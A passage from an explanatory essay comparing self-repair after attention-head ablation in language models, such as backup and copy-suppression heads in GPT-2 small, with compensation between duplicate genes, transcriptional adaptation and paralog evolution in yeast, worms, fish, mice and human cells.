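E is the unit's contribution to the right verdict. "Own" is the part of E that doesn't depend on the core, and γ (gamma) is the slope, which gives the strength and direction of the unit's response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an average "own" value of about −0.22 and a slope of −0.73. According to the line, it lowers the right verdict by 0.94 in the intact model and by 0.22 once the signal is gone. An ablation study would measure this change as 0.73 logits of self-repair, although the neuron still slightly opposes the right verdict. It supports that verdict only when the core carries the opposite signal.

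Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. This ratio may not be typical of language models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsehood.

Lines fitted to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at +½ and −½, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear, because a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error. Beyond −1, the response flattens and the law no longer holds.

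The size of the slope can also be partly predicted from the weights. The slope tends to be steeper when the direction in which the core writes more closely matches the directions that a unit reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This match can't be used to tell whether the unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also can't be used to distinguish recruitment from release, because a recruited backup would also need suitable weights in advance.

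### Testing the law on the name movers

The most useful test for the dispute is on the name circuit in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and varied their signal between the two names. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

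The other negative head, 11.10, gave a curved response at first, but the response became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7. This fits the finding that the two negative heads compensate for each other.

Four of the seven heads are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a connection already active in the intact model. The connection may well be active, but that doesn't show that the heads were opposing the right answer. A negative slope only means that a unit contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens. One neuron in their Llama model has an "own" value of +0.006 and a slope of −0.004, so it contributes +0.002 in the intact model and +0.006 once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but it supports the right answer with or without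 the signal and behaves like a small backup.

The backups in GPT-2 small seem to fit this second pattern better, at least as a group. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together already supported the right name in the intact model, so release of opposition can't account for their extra contribution. That contribution rose steadily as the name movers weakened, which fits a gradual response that was already present.

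Head 10.6, the nearly dormant backup from the previous section, is harder to explain with the law. Its contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope. This may be because zeroing the name movers removes their whole output, while the dose changes only which name they signal. A head that responds to the presence of a written name, regardless of which one, would react to the zeroing but not to the dose. That would also fit the finding that most backups hardly depend on the part of the output that predicts "Mary". However, the missing slope may not be robust, since all ten heads had reliable slopes when Ahmad and colleagues measured them against a different reference.

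An experiment by Gupta and colleagues on the Pythia models separates the backup heads from the copy-suppression heads more clearly. They hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while every other component still received it. The backups' contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly, and rose only after a full ablation. If the backups responded directly to the retrieval heads, hiding the output should have had much the same effect as an ablation. The copy-suppression heads did contribute more when the researchers cut only their direct input, as expected if they react to the retrieved name itself.

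This result doesn't refute the dose law, which measures a core's influence by every route, but it is evidence against the simple picture in which a head directly suppresses each backup that covers for it. Components in between may relay the signal that the name has already been retrieved, and a backup that still receives this signal would stay inactive.

Release therefore explains the copy-suppression heads and the erasing neurons well, including why they can't help further once little of their opposition to the answer remains. It doesn't explain how heads that already support the answer come to support it more. Recruitment describes those heads better, but it doesn't predict how strongly they respond, and it suggests a sudden switch, whereas the measurements so far show a gradual change. A clear case of recruitment would be a head that contributed nothing until the name movers were weakened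 past some level. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such heads. Looking for one would require weakening the primary heads in small steps and tracking every later head, including those that appear irrelevant in the intact model.

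## How duplicate genes mask the loss of one copy

Geneticists call it buffering when one gene masks the loss of another. Between duplicate genes, or paralogs, buffering can be entirely passive. If both genes make proteins that do the same job, and either gene makes enough, the cell keeps working when one gene stops. Cells sometimes also raise the expression of the remaining gene, but buffering doesn't depend on that.

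*Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells* (Dandage and Landry, 2019) describes a less obvious way for one duplicate to compensate for the loss of the other, which Diss and colleagues proposed after studying yeast. Two paralogous proteins can often bind the same partner proteins because both kept this ability from their common ancestor. In a normal cell, the protein that is more abundant or binds more tightly keeps the other out, so the two seem to have different partners. When researchers delete that protein's gene, the other protein binds the vacant partners. This ability is hard to see in a normal cell, much as a backup head is in an intact model.

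Genes that share an ancestor don't always compensate for each other's loss. Diss and colleagues examined more than 50 pairs of yeast paralogs. In about 20 of them, one protein lost some or all of its interaction partners when the other was absent. Many of these proteins bind to their paralogs, and some became less abundant without them. The nearest equivalent in a neural network is breakage, where later components perform worse after an earlier one is ablated.

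### Measuring the interaction between two genes

To find out whether two genes buffer each other, geneticists knock out each one alone and then both together. They often measure fitness as a growth rate, with the unmodified strain set to 1. They also need a prediction for the double knockout if the two genes have nothing to do with each other. The usual prediction is the product of the two single-knockout fitnesses:

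interaction = fitness of double knockout − (fitness of knockout A × fitness of knockout B)

A genetic interaction is negative when the double knockout grows more slowly than the product of the two single-knockout growth rates. For example, yeast might grow at 0.9 of the normal rate without gene A and at 0.8 without gene B. If the genes don't interact, losing B should remove a fifth of the growth left after losing A, so the double knockout should grow at 0.72. If it grows at 0.30 instead, the interaction is 0.30 − 0.72 = −0.42, and each gene was probably masking part of the other's loss. In the extreme case, both single knockouts grow normally and the double knockout dies, which gives an interaction of −1.

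*Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St.Onge and colleagues, 2008) compared the product with several other predictions for the double knockout. These included an additive rule, which adds up the two losses, and a minimum rule, which predicts that the double knockout will do as well as the worse single knockout.

| Rule | Prediction for 0.9 and 0.8 | Prediction for 1.0 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.72 | 0.80 |
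| Additive | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The rules always agree when one of the single knockouts grows normally, so the choice of rule doesn't matter for a completely dormant backup. It does matter when both genes contribute in the normal cell. Under the minimum rule, a double knockout at 0.72 would count as a negative interaction. Mani and colleagues found that 52% of the negative interactions then on record for yeast came only from studies that used the minimum rule.

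Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, tested the product, additive and minimum rules on more than 20 million yeast strains. Among pairs where the fitter single mutant grew at 72% of the normal rate, the product rule was off by a median of 0.8%. The additive rule predicted growth 9.8% too low and the minimum rule 16.8% too high. Individual pairs varied a good deal around these medians, so a small deviation in one pair is weak evidence of an interaction.

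### The same test on attention heads

The joint-ablation test on heads compares the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses, whereas the genetic test uses a product. But taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* restates the product rule for yeast this way, so that the effects of two knockouts on the logarithm of the growth rate add.

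A logit difference is already a logarithm. It is the natural logarithm of the odds of the right name over the wrong one, so adding losses in logits means multiplying odds. If we treat the three name movers in GPT-2 small as one gene and their eight backups as another, the losses that Gong and colleagues measured convert as follows:

| Removed | Loss in logit difference | Odds as a fraction of the intact odds |
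|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Backups | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Both, predicted | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Both, measured | 1.30 | 0.27 |

The measured loss is 2.2 times the prediction. Gong and colleagues report a ratio of 1.9 because they divide the same loss (1.30) by the sum of the losses from removing each of the eleven heads individually (0.67), whereas this table treats each group as a single unit. On the genetic scale, the interaction is 0.27 − 0.56 = −0.29. The two tests have the same logic, but they measure very different things, the odds in a naming task and the growth of a cell.

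Researchers who ablate attention heads also have to choose a suitable scale. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, describes three heads as backups that can substitute for one another. It compares joint and separate ablations by their KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads have the same effect on the logits and neither compensates for the other, ablating both therefore gives a KL divergence about twice the sum of the separate ones. This makes a joint effect larger than the sum weaker evidence of backup when measured in KL divergence than in logits.

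Testing pairs can also miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that when several heads are removed, the change in another head's effect equals the sum of its interactions with every combination of the removed heads. Three name movers give seven such terms: one for each head, one for each pair and one for all three together. If a backup responded only when all three were removed, the first six terms would be zero, and no test of two heads at a time would find it. The same problem arises in large gene families, because a third paralog may compensate for the two that an experimenter has removed.

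### Comparing duplicates with single-copy genes

Surveying double knockouts is laborious because yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form some 18 million possible pairs. Many surveys have therefore relied on single knockouts and compared genes that have a paralog with genes that don't.

Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, did this across the yeast genome. They used growth measurements for strains that each lacked one gene, taken in five growth media, and left out genes of unknown function. One of the researchers, Gu (2023), in *Evolution of Genetic Robustness*, gives these results:

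| Effect of deleting the gene | 1,275 single-copy genes | 1,147 genes with a paralog |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | 29.0% | 12.4% |
| Weak or none (fitness above 0.95 in all five media) | 39.5% | 64.3% |

If the duplicated genes would otherwise have given the same results as the single-copy ones, their copies account for the extra 24.8 percentage points. That is about 284 genes, or 23% of the sample's deletions that had little or no effect. Gu and colleagues estimate the share at a quarter or more. They consider this a lower bound, partly because some deletions may have had no effect only because yeast didn't need the gene in those five media.

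Two further results fit the idea that the copies compensate for each other. The more the protein sequences of two paralogs had diverged, the less often deleting one was harmless. In 72 of 98 pairs where the two deletions had different effects, deleting the more highly expressed copy did more damage.

Hannay, Marcotte and Vogel (2008), in *Buffering by gene duplicates*, extended the comparison to seven bacteria, yeast, worm, fly and mouse. They measured how much a duplicate raises the chance of surviving the loss of a gene:

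C = (share of duplicated genes an organism can lose and survive) ÷ (the same share for single-copy genes) − 1

C was significantly positive in nine of the eleven organisms, but never above 0.13. It was 0.12 in yeast, 0.09 in the worm and 0.01 in the fly. Hannay and colleagues found the contribution surprisingly small, given that duplicates make up as much as 80% of some genomes.

The formula makes the effect look smaller than it is, though. Most organisms survive the loss of most single-copy genes, which leaves little room for improvement. The yeast counts imply that about 22% of single-copy genes were essential, compared with 13% of genes with duplicates. A 12% gain in survival therefore means about two fifths fewer lethal losses. C could not have exceeded 0.29 in yeast even if every duplicate had been a perfect backup.

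A more serious weakness of all these comparisons is that less important genes may be more likely to have duplicates, for example because an extra copy of an essential gene upsets a finely balanced supply of proteins. Duplicated genes would then look protected even if no copy compensated for the loss of another. The link with sequence divergence in yeast makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but single-knockout surveys can't rule it out.

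Dandage and Landry analysed 455 human cell lines and found that, in every line, losing a gene with a paralog did less harm on average than losing a single-copy gene. The result is clearly reproducible, but repeating the survey in more cells doesn't help much to rule out bias in which genes have duplicates. The lines all have essentially the same set of human genes, so any such bias would appear in all 455.

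### The mouse puzzle

In mice, the expected advantage of duplicates seemed to be missing. Su, Wang and Gu (2014), in *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness*, found that 46.3% of the duplicated genes in a database of mouse knockouts were essential, compared with 44.8% of single-copy genes. The difference was not statistically significant. They discuss three main explanations:

- Mouse duplicates hardly compensate at all.
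- Important genes are more likely to have duplicates in mice, which hides the compensation. This is the reverse of the bias that could inflate the results in yeast.
- The database contains too few young duplicates, which should compensate best. Individual laboratories had chosen most of the genes, and they may have avoided those whose loss was unlikely to have a visible effect.

The knockout database underrepresents recent duplicates. Duplications from the last 100 million years account for 19.6% of the dated duplicates in the mouse genome but only 1.4% of those in the knockout sample. Recent duplicates were also less often essential. About 23% of the genes duplicated since the main groups of mammals separated were essential, compared with 54% of those duplicated more than 700 million years ago.

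When Su and colleagues correct for the skewed sample of mouse genes, the share of duplicates that are essential falls to 41.7%, which is still not significantly different from the 44.8% for single-copy genes. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that duplicates strongly affect robustness in mice. They suggest that compensation by young duplicates and the greater importance of very old ones may cancel out. If so, the average is a poor guide to whether a particular pair compensates, which only a double knockout can establish.

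### Knocking out both copies

Tischler, Lehner and colleagues (2006) carried out the first large test of this kind in an animal, reported in *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans reveals that redundancy between gene duplicates*. They fed worms bacteria that produced double-stranded RNA matching one or two genes, which reduces the expression of those genes. In 16 of the 143 pairs of duplicates they tested (11%), reducing the expression of both genes did more damage than expected from the effects of reducing each alone. They estimate that the method detects only about half of such interactions when the result is death or sterility, so the true share could be about twice as high.

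For 14 of the 16 pairs, the duplication happened before *C. elegans* and a related worm, *C. briggsae*, separated 80 to 110 million years ago. Duplicate genes in animals, plants and fungi typically have a half-life of about 4 million years. The overlap in these pairs is therefore not just left over from a recent copying event.

In *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used CRISPR to knock out 678 pairs of human paralogs in two cell lines, one from a colon cancer and one from relatively normal blood cells. They found negative interactions in 42 pairs, or 6.2%. Of these, 12 appeared in both lines, 11 only in the cancer cells and 19 only in the blood cells.

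They also reanalysed an earlier screen of 4,859 pairs in 11 cell lines. In that screen, 120 pairs (2.5%) counted as broad compensators, which usually meant a negative interaction in more than 40% of the lines tested. Another 566 pairs compensated in fewer lines. So whether two genes buffer each other often depends on the cell type.

Across the human screens, a typical cell line showed negative interactions in 3.6% of paralog pairs, compared with about 1.7% of random gene pairs. Shen and colleagues cite much higher rates for paralogs in yeast (about 30%) and worms (about 11%). The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, and human gene families often have more than two members that could compensate for one another. The screens also cover only about 6% of the roughly 80,000 human paralog pairs, and measuring growth in a dish would miss compensation that matters only in an embryo.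 Even so, most human paralogs tested so far don't measurably buffer each other, so having a paralog doesn't reliably indicate that a gene has a backup.

### Buffering without copies

The yeast table also suggests a second kind of buffering. Nearly two fifths of the single-copy genes, which had no recognisable paralog, could be deleted with little or no effect. Yeast may not have needed some of them in the media tested. For others, an alternative pathway (a different series of reactions or signals) may have produced the same result. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* compares such pathways to parallel electrical circuits, where current still flows when one branch breaks.

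Tischler and colleagues checked their method with a well-known example from the worm. Two groups of genes, synMuv A and synMuv B, form separate pathways needed for the vulva to develop normally. Worms that lose a gene from only one pathway develop normally, but worms that lose one from each develop several vulva-like structures. Paralogs that buffer each other produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether two genes are copies.

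Among yeast gene pairs whose joint loss causes sickness or death, only 2% have detectably similar sequences, according to work that Hannay and colleagues cite. This is consistent with the high rate of buffering among yeast paralogs, because paralogs are a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. A paralog is still a sensible first candidate when looking for a gene's backup. Some of the remaining pairs may be duplicates so old that their sequences no longer match, as Gu points out for genes that appear to have no copy.

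The distinction between copies and pathways does not describe how similar the parts' current functions are. Degeneracy is the partial overlap in function between structurally different parts, regardless of their origin. Both unrelated genes and paralogs that have diverged can be degenerate.

The paralogs *ROCK1* and *ROCK2* arose by duplication, but each compensates for the loss of the other only in some respects. Mouse embryos partly compensate for the loss of either gene but die without both. In the brain, losing either one reduces the density of spines, the small outgrowths through which neurons receive signals, but only the loss of *ROCK2* changes the spines' shape.

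### Which kind backup heads resemble

A newly duplicated gene is a poor match for a backup head in both origin and behaviour. Backup heads are not copies of the name movers, because standard training adjusts all of a model's weights together and has no step that copies one head's weights to another. Several backup heads also do other work in the intact model.

An alternative pathway is a closer comparison, but it is more independent than the backup heads are. The synMuv B pathway can prevent the defect when a synMuv A gene fails. The model has several ways to carry out the last step of the task but no complete second route to the answer, because the backup heads depend on many of the same earlier heads as the name movers. Removing those earlier heads therefore does much more damage than removing the name movers.

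The heads seem best described as degenerate at that last step, because several heads that behave differently elsewhere can all copy the right name there. The closest parallel among genes is a pair of old, diverged paralogs like *ROCK1* and *ROCK2*, as long as we compare only what the heads and genes do now.

The yeast proteins that compete for partners are a plausible parallel for dormant backup heads, since one part's activity hides what the other can do. The mechanisms differ, though, because a protein physically occupies its partner, whereas a name mover head leaves the name in place for any later head to read. In Pythia models, hiding the main retrieval heads' output from the backup heads did not activate the backups, so whatever holds them back there seems to act indirectly.

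Degeneracy describes only part of self-repair. Copy-suppression heads restore some of the score by opposing the answer less, but they don't perform the same function as the name movers. Because the backup heads are degenerate rather than true spares, an engineer who deletes one may also lose whatever else it does.

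## Compensation triggered by a mutation and by an ablation

A paralog that already makes enough protein can mask the loss of a similar gene without changing. In some cases, though, the remaining gene becomes more active after the loss, much as some attention heads contribute more after an ablation. The best-studied response of this kind in animals starts with the breakdown of the damaged gene's RNA, and it can occur even when the gene's protein is still present.

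### A mutation that does less harm than a knockdown

A cell makes a protein by copying the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), a step called transcription, and then translating the mRNA into protein. A mutation changes the gene itself, while a knockdown reduces the gene's output and leaves the gene intact. One common knockdown tool is a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to the mRNA and blocks translation.

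Knocking down the zebrafish gene *egfl7* and mutating it have different effects, though they should have similar ones. Morpholinos against the gene cause severe blood vessel defects. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) deleted four bases from the gene, which left little or no working protein. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had brain haemorrhages. The mutants otherwise looked normal and grew into fertile adults.

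The vessel defects in normal embryos came mostly from losing Egfl7, not from the obvious alternative, morpholino toxicity, and the mutants were somehow coping without the protein. A toxic morpholino should also harm mutants, which have no working Egfl7 protein left to lose. Rossi and colleagues injected it into a mixed group of embryos, a quarter of which should have been full mutants, and picked out 32 with vessel defects. Only 3 of these were full mutants, compared with the 8 expected if the morpholino harmed all embryos equally. At half the dose, only 1 of the 42 embryos picked out was a full mutant.

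To find out how the mutants compensated, the researchers compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a differed significantly, and it was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Three emilin genes were more active in the mutants but not in embryos treated with the morpholino. Emilins share an important functional region with Egfl7, and injecting emilin mRNA prevented the circulation defects in a significant proportion of the morpholino-treated embryos.

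Mutating a second gene, *vegfaa*, raised the expression of its paralog *vegfab*, but blocking the Vegfaa protein did not. The trigger for this response therefore had to come before the loss of protein function.

Higher expression alone doesn't show that a gene compensates. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure* reports a more direct test, also in zebrafish. Mutants without *bag3* have normal hearts and muscles, and much higher expression of a related gene, *bag2*. Knocking down *bag2* caused severe heart and muscle defects in these mutants but no visible harm in normal embryos. The name movers and their backups show the same pattern when researchers ablate them separately and together.

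### Decay as the trigger

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, traced the response, known as transcriptional adaptation, to the faulty mRNA. Their account has four steps:

1. A mutation creates a premature stop codon, a signal that ends translation too early.
2. The cell's quality control recognises the faulty mRNA and breaks it down.
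3. Fragments of the mRNA, or proteins that accompany them, reach the nucleus and find genes with a similar sequence.
4. The cell transcribes those genes more.

They tested the second step by separating the decay of the mRNA from the loss of the protein:

| Experiment | Does the mRNA decay? | Is normal protein present? | Does the similar gene become more active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature stop codon | Yes | No | Yes |
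| The same mutation, with normal mRNA added | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Premature stop codon, but the mRNA stays stable | Little or none | No | No |
| Whole gene or its promoter deleted | There is no mRNA to decay | No | No, or much less |
| Normal embryo injected with unstable RNA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(A promoter is the stretch of DNA where transcription starts.) The response follows the decay in every row and doesn't follow the protein.

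This also explains the *egfl7* fish. When El-Brolosy and colleagues deleted the entire gene, emilin expression rose less than it did after a four-base deletion, and the fish developed more severe vessel defects, although both mutations remove the protein. *HoxB-derived hoxba and hoxbb clusters are essential for the anterior–posterior positioning* reports a similar result in fish that already lacked a related group of genes. Some of these fish had no pectoral fins when *hoxb5b* was completely deleted, but none lacked fins when the gene had only a small mutation. The effect of the full deletion was incomplete, since only 3 of 120 offspring lacked fins when about 7 or 8 should have had the full combination of deletions.

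As evidence for the third step, El-Brolosy and colleagues found that in three mouse cell models, at least half of the genes similar to the mutated gene became more active, compared with at most 21% of the other genes. Sequence similarity is therefore a useful predictor but not a sufficient one. Some of the increases also had another cause, since 5 of the 12 similar genes that became more active in cells with a mutated *Actg1* gene also did so when the whole gene was missing.

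A rival model gives a larger role to the premature stop codon. In this model, a protein called Upf3a binds to the faulty mRNA and helps to activate related genes, and decay isn't required. In *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025) tested whether decay is enough without a premature stop codon. They used the enzyme Cas13d to cut normal *Actg1* mRNA in mouse cells. After 14 hours, the paralog *Actg2* was more active, while the amount of ACTG1 protein had not visibly changed. This is strong evidence that decay can start the response. It doesn't rule out the Upf3a route for other genes, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether they had triggered transcriptional adaptation or something that only resembles it.

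Their result also changes how to interpret the original puzzle. Morpholinos and Cas13d both knock down a gene, but a morpholino blocks the mRNA without destroying it, whereas Cas13d cuts it into fragments, which seem to matter for compensation.

### How the signal reaches the other gene

Quality control breaks down faulty mRNA in the cytoplasm, but transcription takes place in the nucleus. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, searched for a protein that could connect the two. They used mouse cells in which the *Actg1* mRNA lacks its stop codon, a defect that also leads to decay. They added a working copy of *Actg1* so that a shortage of its protein couldn't explain the response. Then they knocked out genes across the genome and measured how much *Actg2* mRNA remained.

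Among RNA-binding proteins, ILF3 had the strongest effect. Removing it lowered *Actg2* expression in the mutant cells but not in normal ones. The faulty *Actg1* mRNA still decayed, so ILF3 must act after that step. ILF3 also moves between the cytoplasm and the nucleus, which a carrier of the signal would have to do.

The researchers tested overlapping pieces of the whole mRNA to find which part matters. The effective pieces shared a stretch of 75 nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA. Adding this fragment alone to normal cells raised *Actg2*, as long as ILF3 was present. The fragment includes 20 nucleotides that match *Actg2* perfectly, and a few mutations in that part eliminated the effect. MIT Biology's *New insights into a hidden process that protects cells from harmful mutations* reports that Jonathan Weissman, one of the researchers, thinks this shows "a regulated system" rather than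 a generic stress response.

The proposed target is antisense RNA, which cells often produce by transcribing the opposite strand of a gene and which can pair with the gene's normal RNA. In the working model, a fragment of *Actg1* mRNA pairs with antisense RNA at the *Actg2* gene and brings ILF3 there, and ILF3 recruits proteins that increase transcription. Using an engineered protein to bring ILF3 directly to the antisense RNA raised *Actg2* expression. This supports the last part of the model, but nobody has followed a natural fragment through all of these steps.

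To look beyond *Actg1*, El-Brolosy and colleagues compared mutations that should produce faulty mRNA with a method that suppresses transcription, for 84 genes in human cells. They found 754 candidate pairs in which mutating one gene raised the second gene's activity more than suppressing the first gene's transcription did. Most of these second genes became less active when ILF3 was missing. The candidates still need individual confirmation, but ILF3 probably matters for more than the actin genes.

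### Where the response is missing

Yeast shows that mRNA decay doesn't always lead to compensation. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, studied 282 wild strains with two copies of each gene and found 2,863 cases where one copy had a mutation expected to cut the protein short. The mutated copies left less mRNA than the healthy ones, as expected if decay was working. But the healthy copies were typically about 8% less active than the same genes in other strains, and paralogs about 6% less. Randomly chosen genes were also slightly less active, though the difference was smaller.

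Among the quarter of genes whose expression varies least between strains, the healthy copy was only 2.7% more active than expected by chance. The remaining healthy copy may have made compensation unnecessary. That can't be the whole explanation, since zebrafish with one healthy copy still respond, though less strongly. Yeast also lacks ILF3 and the small-RNA pathway that worms use instead, and it tends to break down faulty mRNA from one end, nucleotide by nucleotide, which may leave few usable fragments. Marszałek and colleagues add that most of these mutations may do too little harm for a compensation mechanism to evolve.

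Yeast paralogs nevertheless often buffer each other, and in screens so far they have done so more often than human paralogs. Buffering between duplicates therefore doesn't depend on transcriptional adaptation.

Even in species that have the response, it can depend on cell type. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports it for a gene family in human nerve cells early in development but not later.

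### Compensation through protein levels

The amount of a paralog's protein can also rise without any faulty mRNA. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* examined 930 tumours, many of which had lost one copy of a gene outright. Losing a copy was associated with more protein from a paralog in 603 of 5,128 tests (12%) and with less in 532 (10%).

About half of the increases in protein came without a significant increase in mRNA. The study suggests an explanation for some of them. Many proteins work only as parts of a larger complex, and cells often make more of them than the complexes can hold and break down the surplus. When two paralogs compete for places in a complex, as some yeast paralogs compete for partners, losing one leaves more places for the other. More of the second protein then enters complexes and less of it breaks down, so its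 total amount rises even if the cell makes it at the same rate.

The genes *SMARCA2* and *SMARCA4* fit this account. Their proteins occupy the same complex but never at the same time, and tumours that had lost *SMARCA2* had more SMARCA4 protein but no more of its mRNA. The tumour data are correlations, and in some tumours the higher protein level may have come first and made the loss tolerable. In cell-line experiments, which give better evidence of cause, knocking out a gene raised the protein level of a paralog in 14 of 46 pairs and lowered it in 3. The researchers had chosen genes likely to show compensation, so these numbers don't indicate how common compensation is.

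### Comparing the cell with the network

The two kinds of biological response differ from each other as much as either differs from self-repair:

| | Transcriptional adaptation | Competition for places in a complex | Self-repair in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decay of mRNA | Loss of a competing protein | Change in the residual stream |
| Signal | RNA fragments, probably with ILF3 | Vacant places | The stream itself |
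| What responds | Genes with a similar sequence | Proteins that fit the same places | Later components that read what changed, and the final normalisation |
| What changes | Rate of transcription | Rate of protein breakdown | Outputs, with fixed weights |
| Speed | Hours | Not measured in the tumours | Within the same run |

Self-repair most resembles transcriptional adaptation in that the kind of damage affects the response. Two mutations can remove the same protein from fish, yet one can leave the fish much healthier than the other. Likewise, the amount of self-repair depends partly on the replacement value used in an ablation. Geneticists can avoid transcriptional adaptation by deleting the whole gene, which leaves no faulty mRNA. Ablation has no exact equivalent, since even zero is a replacement value, but researchers can exclude self-repair by measuring only the direct effect.

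In both systems, experimenters can trigger compensation without disabling the gene or attention head. Unstable RNA triggers it in a healthy embryo. In the Pythia models, copy-suppression heads suppressed less when Gupta and colleagues blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching them, although that output still reached the final scores.

The parallel between genes and attention heads does not extend to the signal that triggers compensation. A gene's function usually depends on its protein, while the signal for transcriptional adaptation comes from its RNA. An ordinary mutation can therefore remove the function and create the signal at the same time. An attention head has only one output, which contributes to the answer and which later components also read. No one has found a separate signal in a language model that marks a component as damaged.

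In a rescue experiment, adding normal mRNA to mutant zebrafish did not stop transcriptional adaptation. But given the architecture, restoring an ablated head's original output to the residual stream would have to stop self-repair, because every later component would receive its original input.

Transcriptional adaptation tends to affect genes that resemble the damaged gene. In a network, a later component responds if its weights make it sensitive to the missing head's output or to other changes caused by the ablation, whether or not it resembles that head. An exact copy of the head in the same layer wouldn't respond, because heads in the same layer don't affect each other.

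Two of the eight backup name movers, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so removing those three name movers can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. Their measured effect can grow only because the final normalisation rescales it. Apart from this rescaling, they are like a paralog whose expression stays the same after the other gene is lost.

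The cell's response can also last. Xie and colleagues found that the DNA around *Actg2* was more accessible in cells that had carried an *Actg1* mutation for at least 28 days, but not in cells after five days of cutting the mRNA. An ablated model doesn't undergo a similar slow change unless researchers train it further.

### Is ordinary feedback a better match?

Feedback regulation, in which the amount or activity of a product affects how much more the cell makes or keeps, is closer to self-repair in most respects. It needs no damage signal, and restoring the missing product should end the response. In mice, for example, the Rpl22 protein binds to the mRNA of its paralog *Rpl22l1* and makes it less stable, which keeps the Rpl22l1 protein scarce. Losing Rpl22 removes this restraint. The restraint on backup heads is similar but seems to be less direct.

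Some feedback in yeast also depends on whether the cell needs the missing function. The tumour study cites earlier work on 202 pairs of paralogs, where deleting one gene raised the other's protein level in just over 10% of pairs, and only in conditions where the function mattered for growth. Rushing and Nanda's hypothesis about backup heads is similar in that a backup would move a name only if no earlier head had done so.

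Self-repair grows as the name movers weaken, and transcriptional adaptation is also graded, so a graded response doesn't help to choose between the two comparisons. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, *Actg2* rose more in cells that had lost 93% of their *Actg1* mRNA than in cells that had lost 53%.

Feedback is still an imperfect match because a transformer has no loop within a single pass. In a cell, a rise in one protein can affect the process that produced it, and the levels can settle over hours or days. In a transformer, a change affects only later layers, so the components before the ablated head can't adjust to its loss and each component after it can respond only once.

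## What becomes of duplicate genes and of redundant heads

The compensation described so far depends on which parts an organism or a model has when one of them fails. But mutations alter duplicate genes over many generations, and training alters attention heads over many thousands of steps, so a part that has a backup at one point may not have one later.

### Four fates of a duplicate gene

Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno’s hypothesis*, list four things that can happen after a gene duplicates:

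- One copy loses its function.
- The copies divide the original gene's functions between them.
- One copy gains a new function.
- Both copies stay as they are because the organism benefits from a larger amount (or dosage) of the product.

The third outcome has attracted the most interest because it could explain where new genes come from. Susumu Ohno proposed the best-known explanation in 1970. When an organism has only one copy of a gene, natural selection removes most mutations that damage it. After a duplication, one copy can perform the original function while the second accumulates mutations that selection would previously have removed. Some combination of these mutations may eventually give the second copy a new function.

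The main objection is that a mutation will probably break the spare copy before another gives it a useful new function, because harmful mutations are much more common. Selection for the old function could keep the copy intact, but it would also remove many of the mutations that might lead to a new function. Geneticists call this problem Ohno's dilemma.

Many duplicate genes disappear quickly, as expected if the spare copy usually breaks. But *Complexity of Gene Expression Evolution after Duplication* describes studies of enzymes in polyploids, organisms with extra sets of chromosomes, that did not find this rapid loss, so something must be preserving some of the copies.

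### How harmful mutations can preserve both copies

Force, Lynch and colleagues (1999), in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations*, argued that harmful mutations can themselves make both copies necessary. This is the duplication-degeneration-complementation model. Suppose a gene has two switches, stretches of DNA that turn it on in particular tissues. One switch works in the brain and the other in the limbs. After the gene duplicates, the following can happen:

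1. A mutation destroys the brain switch of copy 1. This does no harm, because copy 2 is still active in the brain.
2. Copy 2 now has the only working brain switch, so selection removes any mutation that destroys it.
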